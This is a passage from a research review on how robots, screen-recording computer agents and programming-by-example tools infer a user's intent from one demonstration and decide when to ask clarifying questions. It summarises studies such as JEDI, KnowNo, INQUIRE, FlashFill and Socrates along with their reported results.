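At the end of the search, the system has a weight for each candidate program, but it runs the best one and discards the rest. Zandonati and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest using the uncertainty to make teaching interactive. In the mug case, the robot would shelve the blue mug and leave the red book, with no record that the book had a 40% chance of belonging on the shelf. The robot needs that probability to calculate whether a question is worth asking.

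Keeping the weights wouldn't fully solve the problem. They add up to 1 across the programs the model proposed, only five at a time in the robot experiments. If the true goal isn't among them, the best of the wrong ones can still receive most of the weight. The weights also ignore how plausible each goal was beforehand, except for the optional preference for short programs. If the model proposed the three goals for the red mug, and their programs were equally long, each would get a third, not 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Before using these weights to decide when to ask, a robot would need a way to check how often a goal with a weight of, say, 0.8 is right.

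### What a few words can settle

A short instruction can rule out goals that the planner can't tell apart. Masked IRL, Hwang and colleagues' method for working out what "stay away" refers to, also uses instructions to tell the robot which details to ignore. It represents each moment as 19 numbers, which give the position and rotation of the robot arm's hand, a table, a laptop and a person. A language model reads the instruction and marks the numbers that matter. For "stay away from the laptop", these are the positions of the hand and the laptop.

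The robot then learns a reward function from the demonstrations, with a penalty if changing a number the language model marked irrelevant also changes the reward. This makes it less likely to learn a preference for staying near the table just because the demonstrated path happened to pass there. If those numbers were deleted instead, the robot could not recover if the language model had marked the wrong ones.

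Hwang and colleagues report that their method performs up to 15% better than earlier methods that combine language with demonstrations, and uses up to 4.7 times less data. It learns one reward model from many demonstrations of different preferences, so these figures don't show what it could learn from a single demonstration. When an instruction such as "stay away" has several possible meanings, the language model lists them all and the robot trains on each. This produces more training data, but some of it may reflect meanings the person never intended, and the robot doesn't ask which one was right.

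In *JEDI*, Liang, He and colleagues (2026) study what a robot does when words and demonstrations disagree. Their system compresses each demonstration into a short set of numbers and learns to predict from them what the robot should see at the next important moment, such as when the gripper closes. Training requires the predictions to get worse when the numbers come from a different task, or from the same task done in a different way. This forces the system to keep details it might otherwise lose, such as the order of the steps. They compared it with an otherwise identical system that learned only to predict the robot's actions.

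In one simulated test, the robot received a single demonstration and no instruction, in a scene that allowed ten different tasks. JEDI achieved the demonstrated goal in 74.9% of attempts, compared with 34.1% for the action-only system. Other tests asked the robot to put two objects into a container:

| What the robot received | Correct result | JEDI | Action-only system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction doesn't mention the order | Demonstrated order | 84.1% | 52.2% |
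| Instruction contradicts eight demonstrations | Instructed order | 78.8% | 45.0% |

Liang and colleagues tested a physical robot on two conflicts between an instruction and a demonstration. In one, the instruction was to put an object in a basket, but the video showed a hand putting it in a tray. JEDI followed the instruction in 6 of 10 trials with one demonstration and in 8 of 10 with eight demonstrations.

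These results depend on what the researchers counted as correct. They assumed that the instruction should override the demonstration whenever the two conflict. This is often sensible, but people sometimes say "basket" when they mean "tray". A conflict shows that at least one of the two signals is misleading, so it may be a good time to ask. For the other row of the table, the researchers assumed that the person cared about the order they showed, but the person may have picked up the nearer object first without thinking about it. Copying that order does no harm if both orders are equally easy, but it could waste time in a kitchen with a different layout.

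Liang and colleagues also warn that a robot that follows demonstrations more faithfully will follow wrong or harmful ones too. They recommend controlling who can add demonstrations and keeping separate safety limits.

### Agents taught by a screen recording

Several computer agents can now learn an office procedure from a recording of someone's screen. Suppose a person submitting an expense claim records themselves opening the March folder, attaching a taxi receipt, entering 42.50 and choosing cost centre 300. Next month the receipt and the amount will change, but the recording doesn't show whether the cost centre will. It could depend on the person, the project or the type of expense.

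*ShowUI-Aloha* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records video, mouse clicks and keystrokes as a user demonstrates a task. A vision-language model then describes each step, including what is on the screen, what the user seems to intend, what they do and what should happen next. When the agent carries out a new task, a planner uses these descriptions as a flexible guide and takes details such as file names from the new request. The system writes down only one interpretation of each step. A user could read and edit the text, but Zhang and colleagues don't describe a stage at which the user checks it.

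*UI-Mate* (2026), by the Tencent Hy Frontier Team, describes a similar agent that divides the recording into subtasks. Each subtask has a goal, a test for completion, and a description of the actions without screen coordinates. The agent also sees the current screen, which takes priority if it differs from the recording. Its training includes recordings that match the task, partly differ from it, or are irrelevant, so that it learns when to depart from the example. The accompanying app lets users oversee what the agent does.

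In *Work2Skill* (2026), one agent studies the recording and writes reusable instructions, deciding what varies before the new task starts. Its guidelines require it to replace details such as a particular file name with a description of what the task needs, and to keep rules, calculations and stopping points. If the recording leaves something unclear, the instructions must include a check to make later or state the limitation. For the expense claim, they might include a step to confirm which cost centre applies. This is the only one of the three methods described here with an explicit rule for recording such doubts. However, the agent that writes the instructions has tools only for examining files, images and video, so it can look at the recording again but can't ask the person who made it. An automatic check verifies the format of the instructions but not whether they are correct.

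The three systems use different recordings and tests, so the gains below aren't comparable with each other.

| System | Recording | Test | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShowUI-Aloha | A person doing a similar task with changed details | 30 desktop tasks | Success rose from 36.7% to 63.3% |
| *UI-Mate* | A stronger agent doing the same task | 33 office tasks | Success rose from 17.2% to 35.4% |
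| *Work2Skill* | A person doing the same task | 286 desktop and web tasks | Average score rose by 3.1 to 7.5 points out of 100, depending on the model |

Of the three systems, ShowUI-Aloha provides the best evidence that an agent can adapt a recording to a new case. In one test, the person copied a single picture between folders, and the agent had to copy all files whose names had a certain ending while keeping their folder structure. ShowUI-Aloha completed 217 of a larger set of 361 tasks (60.1%). In the main tests of the other two systems, the recording showed the same task the agent had to do, so an agent could score well without working out which details should change. *UI-Mate* also introduces 45 tasks with human recordings of related but different tasks, which would test this directly, but leaves the full evaluation to future work.

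In all three cases, the agent also received a written request, so it already knew the purpose of the task and mostly learned from the recording how to do it. For example, an agent without a recording edited a file and tried to save the change to a shared code repository, but it never copied the file into the repository's folder. The recording showed that missing step. These gains show that an agent can learn a procedure from one example, but they are weaker evidence that it can infer the purpose from the example alone. OpenAI's Record & Replay and Anthropic's Record a skill for Claude let ordinary users teach an agent this way, and those users may write much shorter requests than the ones in a benchmark.

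### What success rates leave out

A success rate counts a task as failed whether the agent got stuck, stopped because it was unsure, or confidently did the wrong thing. Zhang and colleagues found that ShowUI-Aloha's most common error was choosing the wrong element on the screen, often because several icons looked alike. This is a mistake in reading the screen rather than inferring intent, but the tasks came with clear requests and a known correct result, so the agent had few opportunities to misunderstand what the user wanted.

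An average success rate can also hide inconsistency. *UI-Mate* points out that an agent may fill in unstated details differently each time it runs. A 50% success rate could describe an agent that always completes the same half of its tasks, or one that completes each task on half of its runs. A user can learn which tasks to give the first agent but can't rely on the second for any task.

A high success rate also does not show that the machine used the demonstration. Liang and colleagues trained one version of JEDI that always received an instruction, whereas the standard version received one only half of the time. With one demonstration, this change reduced success on ordinary tasks only from 79.8% to 74.3%. But when the demonstration showed a different goal from the usual one and there was no instruction, the share of attempts that followed the demonstration fell from 74.9% to 45.1%. The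 robot could often succeed at ordinary tasks by reading the instruction, so those tasks mostly hid the difference.

To measure confident errors, researchers would need to record the machine's confidence before it acts, test it in scenes where the plausible goals call for different actions, and let it ask questions. Suppose two robots each act correctly without asking in 57% of cases. The first detects the other 43% and asks a question, which subtracts 1 point and always leads to the right action. The second acts wrongly in all of them. If a right action scores 10 points and a wrong one −10, as in the mug case, the first robot averages about 9.6 and the second 1.4. If a wrong action scores −200, the second robot's average falls to about −80, while the first robot's stays the same.

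## Experiments with robots that ask before acting

A robot that can ask for help has to decide whether it has seen enough, what to ask about, and how to ask it. Researchers have mostly studied these decisions one at a time. Most experiments start from demonstrations, but the best-known method with a statistical guarantee starts from instructions.

### Whether the robot has seen enough

Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot that decides for itself when to stop asking for demonstrations. The person sets a tolerance, such as 30%, and the robot repeats four steps after every demonstration:

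1. It draws many reward functions at random from the posterior, so that more plausible ones turn up more often.
2. It works out the best policy for the single most plausible reward function. This is what it would do if the teaching stopped now.
3. For each reward function it has drawn, it calculates how far this policy falls short of the best possible one. A loss of 0% means the policy is as good as the best, and 100% means it is no better than acting at random.
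4. It sorts the losses and looks up a high percentile, usually the 95th. If that loss is within the tolerance, the robot stops. Otherwise it asks for another demonstration.

A random sample can be unrepresentative, so the robot uses a loss ranked slightly above the 95th percentile. With 1,000 reward functions, it takes the 961st smallest loss instead of the 950th.

In the mug case, the robot currently plans to move the blue mug and leave the red book. As before, this misplaces no objects under goal A (mugs), two under B (red things) and one under C (clear table). A robot that moved each object with probability one half would misplace one object on average under any of these goals, so each misplaced object counts as a loss of 100%. The table uses the earlier formula for error-prone choices, with β = 2.

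| What the person has shown | A | B | C | Average loss | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved the red mug when it was alone | 60% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 200% |
| Then moved the red mug and left a red book | 92% | 2% | 6% | 10% | 100% |
| Then did the same again | 98.8% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 1.5% | 0% |

With a tolerance of 30%, a robot that used the average loss would stop after the second demonstration. Under the percentile rule it asks for a third, because there is still an 8% chance that its plan is no better than acting at random. But the rule doesn't account for errors too rare to affect the chosen percentile. In the last row the robot still has a 1.2% chance of being wrong, which matters if it is throwing things away. At the 99th percentile the loss would still be 100%, so the robot would keep asking.

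If the person repeated the first demonstration, with the mug alone on the table, the posterior would stay the same and the robot would ask again. A simpler rule is to stop asking once the robot's policy has stayed the same for several demonstrations in a row. Repeating the mug demonstration would satisfy that rule without giving the robot new information. Trinh and colleagues compared their method with this rule and with another in which the robot holds back some demonstrations and stops asking when its policy predicts them all.

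The comparison used four simulated environments: a grid, a road, a lunar landing, and a robot avoiding a pit of lava. In the grid and on the road, a demonstration was a single action in a single state, so shelving one mug would count as many demonstrations. There, the percentile method was almost always right about when to stop, and it needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the method that held some demonstrations back. The unchanged-policy rule needed slightly fewer but was much less reliable. Older mathematical bounds give a similar guarantee but would require more than 180,000 demonstrations for a tolerance of 30% in a simple grid.

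Eleven people then taught a simulated agent through a website. With a tolerance of 30%, the percentile method stopped after they had shown the right action in 22% of the states in the grid and 25% of those on the road. The other two rules needed between 45% and 69%. People rated the resulting behaviour 4.31 and 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.00 to 4.00 for the other rules, but these differences weren't statistically significant.

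People needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than the simulated teachers, which picked states at random. Trinh and colleagues suggest that people chose more informative states. On the road, where people wrote their own reward function, 8% of their demonstrations weren't the best action under it. In the grid, where the experimenters could supply the reward function, 14% weren't. In simulation, the method remained accurate until roughly 20 to 30% of demonstrations were suboptimal.

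### What to ask about

A robot that needs another demonstration can choose which situation the person demonstrates. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) gives the example of a person who places a vase in the centre of a table once. The person may want it in the centre, anywhere on the table, or above a cup. With an earlier method, the robot asked about the situation where it was least sure what the person would do. With the paper's method, the robot asks about the situation where its current policy has the highest 95th-percentile loss.

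In one example, an agent crossed a grid of coloured squares after seeing one demonstration. With both methods, the agent first asked about the same corner. With the uncertainty-based method, it then asked about another square next to a blue one. But every route from that side crosses blue, so learning how bad blue is can't improve the agent's route. With the risk-based method, it asked about a square next to a yellow one, where the answer could change the route.

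The researchers also applied their method to setting a table. After one demonstration, the robot generated 50 new arrangements of the objects. For each, it compared where it would put the vase with where the person might want it under other plausible reward functions. It then asked for a demonstration in the arrangement with the largest potential error. Over 100 simulated trials, this produced smaller errors than asking about random arrangements, both for the vase and a spoon that belonged in a bowl. A physical robot then carried out the learned preferences, but the teaching was simulated.

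In another test, the agent showed some of its own behaviour and asked the teacher to mark the good and bad parts. A method that aimed to reduce uncertainty learned more from each question than the risk-based method did. But it took about 14 minutes to choose a question, longer than most people would wait, while the risk-based method took a hundredth of a second.

Risk-based questions also work well with a rule for when to stop asking. When Trinh and colleagues let their robot request demonstrations in the states with the highest potential loss, it needed about 13% fewer demonstrations. Neither method calculates the full value of information or weighs it against the burden of asking.

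### Demonstrations, comparisons and corrections

*INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2022) compares four types of query. The robot can ask for a demonstration, show two paths and ask which is better, carry out one path and ask the person to correct it, or ask whether a path is good enough. The algorithm treats each answer as a choice among options, as Jeon and colleagues do, and estimates how much information each possible query would provide. It divides that estimate by the logarithm of the query's assumed burden on the person and picks the query with the highest result.

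The next table applies this rule to the blue mug and the red book, for a person who never makes mistakes. It uses the costs that Fitzgerald and colleagues assumed.

| Query | What the answer settles | Information | Cost | Information / log cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show me what to do with this table | A, B or C | 1.30 bits | 20 | 0.43 |
| Should I move only the mug, or both? | A, or one of B and C | 0.97 bits | 10 | 0.42 |
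| Is it right to move only the mug? | A, or one of B and C | 0.97 bits | 5 | 0.60 |

If every query had the same cost, the robot would ask for a demonstration. With these costs, it asks the yes-or-no question, even though the answer may leave it unsure about the mug. The ratio ranks the queries but can't show whether any of them is worth asking, because it measures how much information the robot would gain, not how much its results would improve.

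Fitzgerald and colleagues tested the algorithm on four simulated problems, including landing a spacecraft and arranging toppings on a pizza. When all queries had the same cost, it usually asked for one demonstration and then switched to comparisons. In the one problem where demonstrations weren't available, it asked for 14 to 18 corrections first. When the researchers used the assumed costs instead, it asked more yes-or-no questions. On average, it learned more accurate reward functions than methods that used only one form of query or a fixed sequence.

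Its advantage was clearest when the robot had to ask every question from the same starting position. A second demonstration from there is nearly identical to the first, whereas a comparison can test something new. This supports asking a question after a single demonstration when the person can't easily show the task in a different setting.

The simulated teacher always gave the best available answer, so the results don't show which form of feedback works best with people. Fitzgerald and colleagues point out that the effect of a mistake depends on the form. A clumsy demonstration may still show roughly what the person wants, but a mistaken "yes" means the opposite of what they intended.

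Some questions are also harder to answer than others. A robot might learn a lot from asking which of two paths is better when they differ by a centimetre, but a person may not be able to tell them apart. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) recommends weighing the information in a correct answer against the person's ability to answer confidently. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, apply a similar idea to a robot that must find one object among several similar ones. The robot chooses a visible attribute to ask about based on how well it separates the objects and how easily the user can answer. They argue that a hard question can take longer overall, because a wrong or uncertain answer leads to more questions.

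People may also prefer to hear what the robot is unsure about. *A survey of robot learning from demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) describes an experiment by Cakmak and Thomaz in which participants judged a robot smartest when it asked about a specific feature, such as whether to keep an object at the same angle.

### Asking about a neglected feature

Merker and colleagues' coffee-carrying robot names the feature it is unsure about and then asks for more demonstrations. The robot has to keep the cup upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from a laptop and a person. In their model, a feature's effect on a demonstration depends on how much it matters to the person multiplied by how much attention they give it, so the robot can't tell from the demonstration whether the person doesn't care about a feature or wasn't paying attention to it.

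The robot takes high variation in a feature as a sign that the person neglected it. What counts as high differs between features, so the researchers simulate many demonstrators in advance, some who attend to a given feature and some who ignore it. The robot then measures how much each feature varies across the real demonstrations and uses Bayes' rule to find the set of neglected features that best explains the pattern. For example, suppose the robot starts with even odds that the person neglected the laptop. If the observed variation in distance from the laptop is four times as likely when people ignore it as when they attend to it, the robot becomes 80% sure that the person neglected it.

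Distance from an irrelevant object, such as an apple, also varies a lot. To avoid pointless questions, a language model first removes features that a typical person wouldn't consider important for the task. This could also remove a feature that matters to one user with an unusual preference.

The robot then says something like "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and asks the person to keep this in mind while demonstrating again. It gives the new demonstrations more weight when learning about distance to the laptop, and the original demonstrations more weight when learning about the other features.

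In simulation, the robot started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features and received up to five more. Asking about the features it had identified as neglected generally led to better rewards than asking about random ones, and did nearly as well as a robot that knew which features the person had neglected. The size of the advantage varied. When the neglected feature was height above the table, the robot did well from the start, because demonstrations that handled the other three features also handled height by chance. With four irrelevant objects added, the method matched or beat random questions in every combination.

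Twelve people then guided a physical Franka robot arm by hand. Each tried three conditions, in varying order, and gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks. The robot asked for demonstrations without guidance in one condition, first carried out its current policy in another so that the person could see what was wrong, and named the neglected feature in the third. The researchers combined the new demonstrations with a fixed initial set and measured how much the learned reward improved on a scale from 0 to 1.

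| What the robot did before asking | Change in reward | Workload | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Carried out its current policy | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Named the neglected feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Naming the feature was the only condition that improved the reward on average, and its advantage over the others was statistically significant. But the improvement was only about 2% of the scale, and the differences in workload and preference weren't significant. People who watched the robot often misidentified what it had misunderstood, although some found it easier to correct a path they could see.

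The benefit also depended on how the robot learned from the answers. When it gave all demonstrations the same weight for every feature, naming the feature changed the reward by −0.017, about the same as the other conditions. People who heard that the laptop was the problem became less careful about the other features, so a robot that didn't allow for this learned that those features mattered less. When the robot used feature-specific weights in all three conditions, the remaining differences weren't significant. But in practice, these weights are justified only if the robot has told the person what to concentrate on.

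The study left out two of the hardest parts of the problem. The robot always named the right feature, so the study didn't test whether it could identify neglected features in real people's demonstrations. The researchers also told participants that all four features mattered, so none of them could be indifferent to the laptop. Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot could first ask whether a feature matters and request more demonstrations only if it does.

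### Asking with a statistical guarantee

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system for robots that follow instructions. Unlike the methods above, it guarantees how often a robot that asks for help will do the right thing. KnowNo uses a language model to propose up to four next steps, such as putting the plastic bowl or the metal bowl in the microwave, and adds "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a confidence score.

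These scores may be badly wrong, so KnowNo uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to set a cutoff that accounts for their errors. Suppose the user wants the robot to succeed 85% of the time, and the researchers have collected 99 example scenarios with known correct answers. They record the model's score for the correct option in each scenario, sort these scores from highest to lowest, and use the 85th as the cutoff. If it is 0.2, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 0.2 in each new scenario. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out, but if both bowls remain, it asks.

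The guarantee requires the new scenario to come from the same source as the 99 examples. If it does, the model's confidence in the scenario's correct option is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 85% chance of being among the top 85, in which case the robot keeps the correct option. The guarantee holds even when the model's scores are poor, but a worse model leaves more options, so the robot asks for help more often. In the kitchen scenarios, the robot had the same planning success with GPT-3.5 as with a better model, but it asked for help 86% of the time instead of 67%.

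Ren and colleagues used 400 example scenarios in practice, which took between 1.5 and 4 hours to label. They compared KnowNo with a robot that never asked:

| Task on a physical robot | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Trials with a question | Completed without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food over several steps | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% | 38% |
| Picking up and disposing of kitchen objects | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% | 51% |

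Asking greatly improved the results, but the robot needed help in most trials. A simpler method with the same planning success asked for help more often, in 100% and 81% of trials.

The guarantee assumes that the person answers correctly, that the text given to the model describes the scene accurately, and that the robot can carry out the chosen step. In the kitchen, the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee also assumes that new scenarios come from the same distribution as the examples. Even then, 85% is an average. If 70% of cases were easy and 30% were hard, a robot could meet the target by succeeding in all of the easy cases and only half of the hard ones.

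The assumption about the distribution may not hold in a home, because homes change over time. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which uses conformal prediction to detect a robot's failures, warns that the guarantee doesn't strictly hold when people's behaviour changes, hardware wears out or sensors drift. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes a related problem in multi-step tasks, where each step affects what the robot sees next. KnowNo deals with this by treating a whole sequence of steps as one example and scoring it by its least confident step. *CoFineLLM* (2025) scores sequences in a similar way and fine-tunes the language model for use with conformal prediction. *INSIGHT* (2025) compares conformal methods with a model trained to predict when a robot needs help, including in scenes with unfamiliar objects and positions,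 where the conformal guarantee formally doesn't apply.

In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) drop the assumption that the robot can carry out any plan. Their robot generates ten possible movements, predicts the result of each, and has a vision-language model judge which results match the instruction, with "none of the above" as an option. Conformal prediction then narrows the options. If one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take control and correct its movement, then learns from the correction.

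A movement can look right only because the robot hasn't considered another intent. Suppose a person asks for a block to go in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten candidate movements put it in the right-hand hole. A model that evaluates only the movements will probably accept them. Yuan and colleagues first have the model list possible intents and their probabilities, so the chance that the person is left-handed adds to the probability of "none of the above".

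Tests of the method used a simulation and a Franka arm that put a cup in one of two bins or a block in one of two holes. Asking questions raised success on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points compared with a similar robot that relied on the model's judgement. When the model reasoned step by step instead of listing intents, it classed almost everything as ambiguous, and the robot asked nearly every time. The full method also needed less human control than two standard ways of collecting corrections. For the cup, people intervened in 6% of time steps, compared with 10% and 16%. These figures count a question as a single time step, so they give little weight to the burden of answering.

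These guarantees haven't solved the problem of inferring intent from a single demonstration, but the same procedure could help. Researchers could collect recordings in which people also state what they meant, then use them to calibrate a threshold for candidate goals. This would address the unverified weights in the system by Zandonati and colleagues. If every goal that passed the threshold required moving the blue mug, the robot could move it without asking. The guarantee would still cover only people and tasks similar to those in the recordings.

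### Patience and daily use

Short laboratory studies provide little evidence of how people would react to these questions at home. Participants in the studies by Trinh and colleagues and Merker and colleagues had agreed to spend a session teaching, so questions didn't interrupt anything else they wanted to do. Merker and colleagues also fixed the number of demonstrations, so better questions couldn't save people any work. With only 11 and 12 participants, these studies could easily miss moderate differences in ratings or workload.

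*CLARA* (2026) reports a user study in which clarifying questions about vague commands led to results closer to what people intended. The study tested visual results and leaves robots in real-world environments to future work. Its findings don't settle whether people would still welcome such questions after a month. They might learn to answer quickly, give clearer instructions to avoid questions, or pick the first option so that the robot proceeds with the task.

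Careless answers would also weaken KnowNo's guarantee. In the kitchen, the robot asked for help in 67% of trials. If people answered one question in ten wrongly, the share of trials with the right plan could fall by up to 7 percentage points, from 87% to about 80%, below the target of 85%. Setting a higher target would make the robot ask more questions and might make people more careless. To measure this effect, researchers would have to leave robots with people for weeks and record how long people take to answer, how often they ignore a question or contradict an earlier answer, and when they turn the questions off.

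## Experiments and user studies in programming by example

Inferring intent from a single demonstration is easier to study in programming by example than in robotics. If the programming language is small, a computer can find every program that fits a user's input-output example, run them all on a new input and compare their outputs. Researchers can therefore measure how ambiguous the example is, and check afterwards whether the chosen program does what the user wanted. This is much harder with a household robot, because researchers have to guess which goals the user might have and need another room for every test.

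A single example usually fits many programs. *Information-theoretic User Interaction* (Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that a typical language for reformatting data may contain up to 10^20 programs that fit one example.

### How FlashFill chooses a program

Microsoft added FlashFill to Excel in 2013. A user types the result they want for one row, and Excel fills in the rest of the column. *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) introduced the small language behind it and a search that takes a fraction of a second on test tasks.

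A FlashFill program joins pieces of text, each either fixed or copied from an input cell. It finds the start and end of a copied piece by character count, such as the fifth character, or by pattern, such as where the second number begins. It can also check what kind of row it has and handle each kind differently.

No computer could list 10^20 programs one at a time, so the tool stores the alternatives for each piece separately. If each half of the output can be produced in 1,000 ways, the tool stores 2,000 items to represent a million programs. Le, Raza and colleagues (2017) report in *Interactive Program Synthesis* that this structure, called a version space algebra, can handle sets of up to 10^50 programs. When the user adds an example, the tool removes the alternatives that no longer fit.

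A ranking function then picks one program, so it acts as a prior. According to Tiwari and colleagues, developers often build it by combining machine learning with manual adjustments based on users' feedback. Even a carefully engineered system may need as many as seven examples to find the right program.

Excel shows the user the filled-in column rather than the program it inferred. Showing the program would help few people. Le and colleagues quote a Microsoft-certified expert's comment on a related tool's output: "If you can understand this, you're a better person than I am." If a row in the column is wrong, the user corrects it, and the correction becomes another example.

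### A wrong phone number that looks right

Le and colleagues use phone numbers to show how FlashFill can go wrong. In a case adapted from theirs, a user types "(033) 555-6694" next to a cell that contains "033 555 6694". Program 1 writes "(033)" as fixed text and copies the last two groups of digits from the cell. Program 2 copies all three groups.

| Cell | Program 1 | Program 2 | What the user wants |
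|---|---|---|---|
| 033 555 6694 | (033) 555-6694 | (033) 555-6694 | (033) 555-6694 |
| 133 485 7829 | (033) 485-7829 | (133) 485-7829 | (133) 485-7829 |
| 555 0122 | (033) 555-0122 | (555) 555-0122 | (033) 555-0122 |

Both programs fit the first row. In the second row, program 1 gives a customer the wrong area code, and the result still looks like a valid phone number. If the user corrects that row, the correction rules out program 1, but program 2 gets the third row wrong because the cell has no area code to copy.

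The user wants a program that copies the area code if there is one and writes 033 otherwise. FlashFill's language can express this with a condition, but the tool must also infer which examples belong to the same branch, and with only a few examples it can infer this incorrectly.

A user will probably notice a mistake in a column of three rows, but checking every row of a large spreadsheet is impractical. Le and colleagues quote a warning from John Walkenbach, who has written several Excel textbooks, that many users would look at a few filled cells and assume the rest were right.

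### Early tools that asked questions

A tool that can find the rows where its candidate programs disagree can ask about those rows instead of leaving the user to search for them. Mayer, Soares and colleagues compared three ways to settle the ambiguity in a 2015 user study, *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example*. Users could give more examples, choose among candidate programs described in plain English, or answer questions about places where the two highest-ranked programs disagreed. Le and colleagues report that users reached the right program much faster and felt much more confident with the questions than with the other two methods. That confidence could have been misplaced, but Mayer reports in a doctoral thesis that users also made fewer errors with the questions and with a view of the program that pointed out ambiguities.

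Le and colleagues then added a rule for when the tool should not ask a question. For each possible question, the tool finds the highest-ranked program that fits each answer the user might give. The question's score is the lowest ranking among these programs. The tool asks the highest-scoring question, or returns the top-ranked program if that question's score is below a threshold.

Suppose the phone-number tool has only programs 1 and 2, and ranks program 2 at 0.9 and program 1 at 0.6. A question about the second row has two possible answers, one from each program, so it scores 0.6. This is above the researchers' threshold of 0.47, so the tool asks. If program 1 ranked at only 0.3, it would be too implausible to justify a question, and the tool would return program 2 without asking.

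The researchers tested this rule on 457 text-editing tasks with a simulated user who always answered correctly. Only two tasks ended with a wrong program. In about a quarter of the tasks, the tool asked at least one unnecessary question, though never more than four. The researchers had set the threshold to the average score on their tasks, so it might work less well on others.

The experiment also measured how many rows a simulated user had to read. Without questions, the user read down the column until the first mistake. Questions reduced the reading in 113 tasks, increased it in 71 and made no difference in 273. A real user might benefit more from questions, because the simulated one never overlooked a mistake.

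The type of question matters too. Le and colleagues also studied a tool that splits lines of log files into fields. A user who only gave examples of where to split needed 8.8 inputs on average. Yes-or-no questions about single split points reduced this only to 8.5. Asking the user to confirm a whole set of split points, alternated with the user's own examples, reduced it to 7.0.

Tiwari and colleagues choose questions by how much information the answer is expected to provide, instead of by the runner-up's ranking. They show that the most informative input to ask about is the one whose output is most uncertain. The answer provides one bit if half the probability lies with programs that print (033) in the second row and half with programs that print (133), and nothing if all candidates print the same thing. Finding the shortest plan of questions is intractable in general, so the tool picks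 one question at a time and stops when the uncertainty about the program falls below a threshold. A lower threshold prevents some wrong programs but leads to more unnecessary questions.

### Questions about an imaginary photo

All of these tools mainly ask questions about data the user already has, and those questions can be hard to answer if the data are complicated. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents Socrates, a tool that instead asks multiple-choice questions about imaginary inputs.

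In their main example, Alice wants to blur every face in her photo collection except her own. She edits one photo to show what she means. In that photo she happens to be blonde, smiling and on the far left, so several programs fit. Earlier tools might next show her a crowded photo and ask her to mark the faces to blur. Socrates asks her to imagine a photo of three people:

- Alice, who is blonde and smiling but not on the far left
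- Person X, who is smiling and on the far left but not blonde
- Person Y, who is blonde but neither smiling nor on the far left.

It then asks who should stay unblurred. Each candidate program leads to a different answer:

| Candidate program | Answer |
|---|---|
| Blur every face except Alice's | Only Alice |
| Blur everyone who isn't smiling | Alice and Person X |
| Blur everyone who isn't blonde | Alice and Person Y |
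| Blur everyone who isn't on the far left | None of the above (only Person X) |

The researchers measure how useful a question is by its disambiguation power, which is the share of candidate programs that it eliminates if the user gives the least helpful answer:

disambiguation power = 1 − (largest number of programs that share an answer) / (number of candidate programs)

With these four programs, the question has a power of 3/4, because every answer leaves one program. Asking only whether Person X should stay unblurred has a power of 1/2, because "yes" and "no" each leave two programs.

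A robot could ask about the red mug in the same way. As soon as the person puts the mug on the shelf, the robot could ask them to imagine a blue mug and a red book on the table and say which should go on the shelf. The three goals lead to three different answers, so the question has a power of 2/3. The robot wouldn't have to wait until the next day, when the person might be out.

Socrates builds each question in four steps:

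1. For every pair of programs, it works out conditions under which their results must differ. For example, the first two programs in the table differ if someone other than Alice is smiling.
2. It combines these conditions into one imaginary input that separates as many pairs as possible, with a penalty for every extra detail.
3. It works out what each program would do with that input and groups the programs by result. If there are too many groups, it merges them into three or four of similar size.
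4. It finds the shortest description that distinguishes each group from the others, and a language model, GPT-4o, turns the question and the descriptions into plain English.

Step 4 can save the user a lot of work. In another example, three programs add up two columns of a table, but one first removes rows that start with a negative number and another first removes rows that start with 0. Socrates describes a table whose two rows start with −1 and 0, and asks how many rows the result has and which value comes first, so the user doesn't have to calculate any sums. When the researchers skipped step 2 and used any condition that separated two programs, the questions became simpler but the tool needed about twice as many.

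After each answer, Socrates removes the programs in the other groups and asks again, until all the remaining programs behave the same way. It has no rule for choosing not to ask. Disambiguation power also gives every program equal weight, however plausible it is, so blurring everyone who isn't on the far left counts as much as blurring everyone except Alice. Socrates may therefore ask about possibilities that most people would dismiss.

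### Perfect scores with perfect users

Barnaby and colleagues prove that Socrates finds a program equivalent to the intended one if that program is among the candidates and the user answers every question correctly. Their main experiment met both conditions. It used 157 tasks, including reorganising tables, converting nested JSON data, editing photos and searching for images. Socrates started each task with two examples, and a simulated user answered its questions without mistakes. Socrates solved every task, but the proof already implied this, so the result mainly shows that the shortcuts in the software didn't cause failures on these tasks.

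Two earlier methods, SampleSy and LearnSy, ask for the output of a chosen input. Under the same conditions, SampleSy found the right program in 77.5% of the table and JSON tasks, and LearnSy in 76.2%. A third earlier method, SmartLabel, did so in 85.5% of the image tasks. On the JSON tasks alone, SampleSy failed about 37% of the time, close to the maximum of 36% that the paper's introduction gives for earlier methods.

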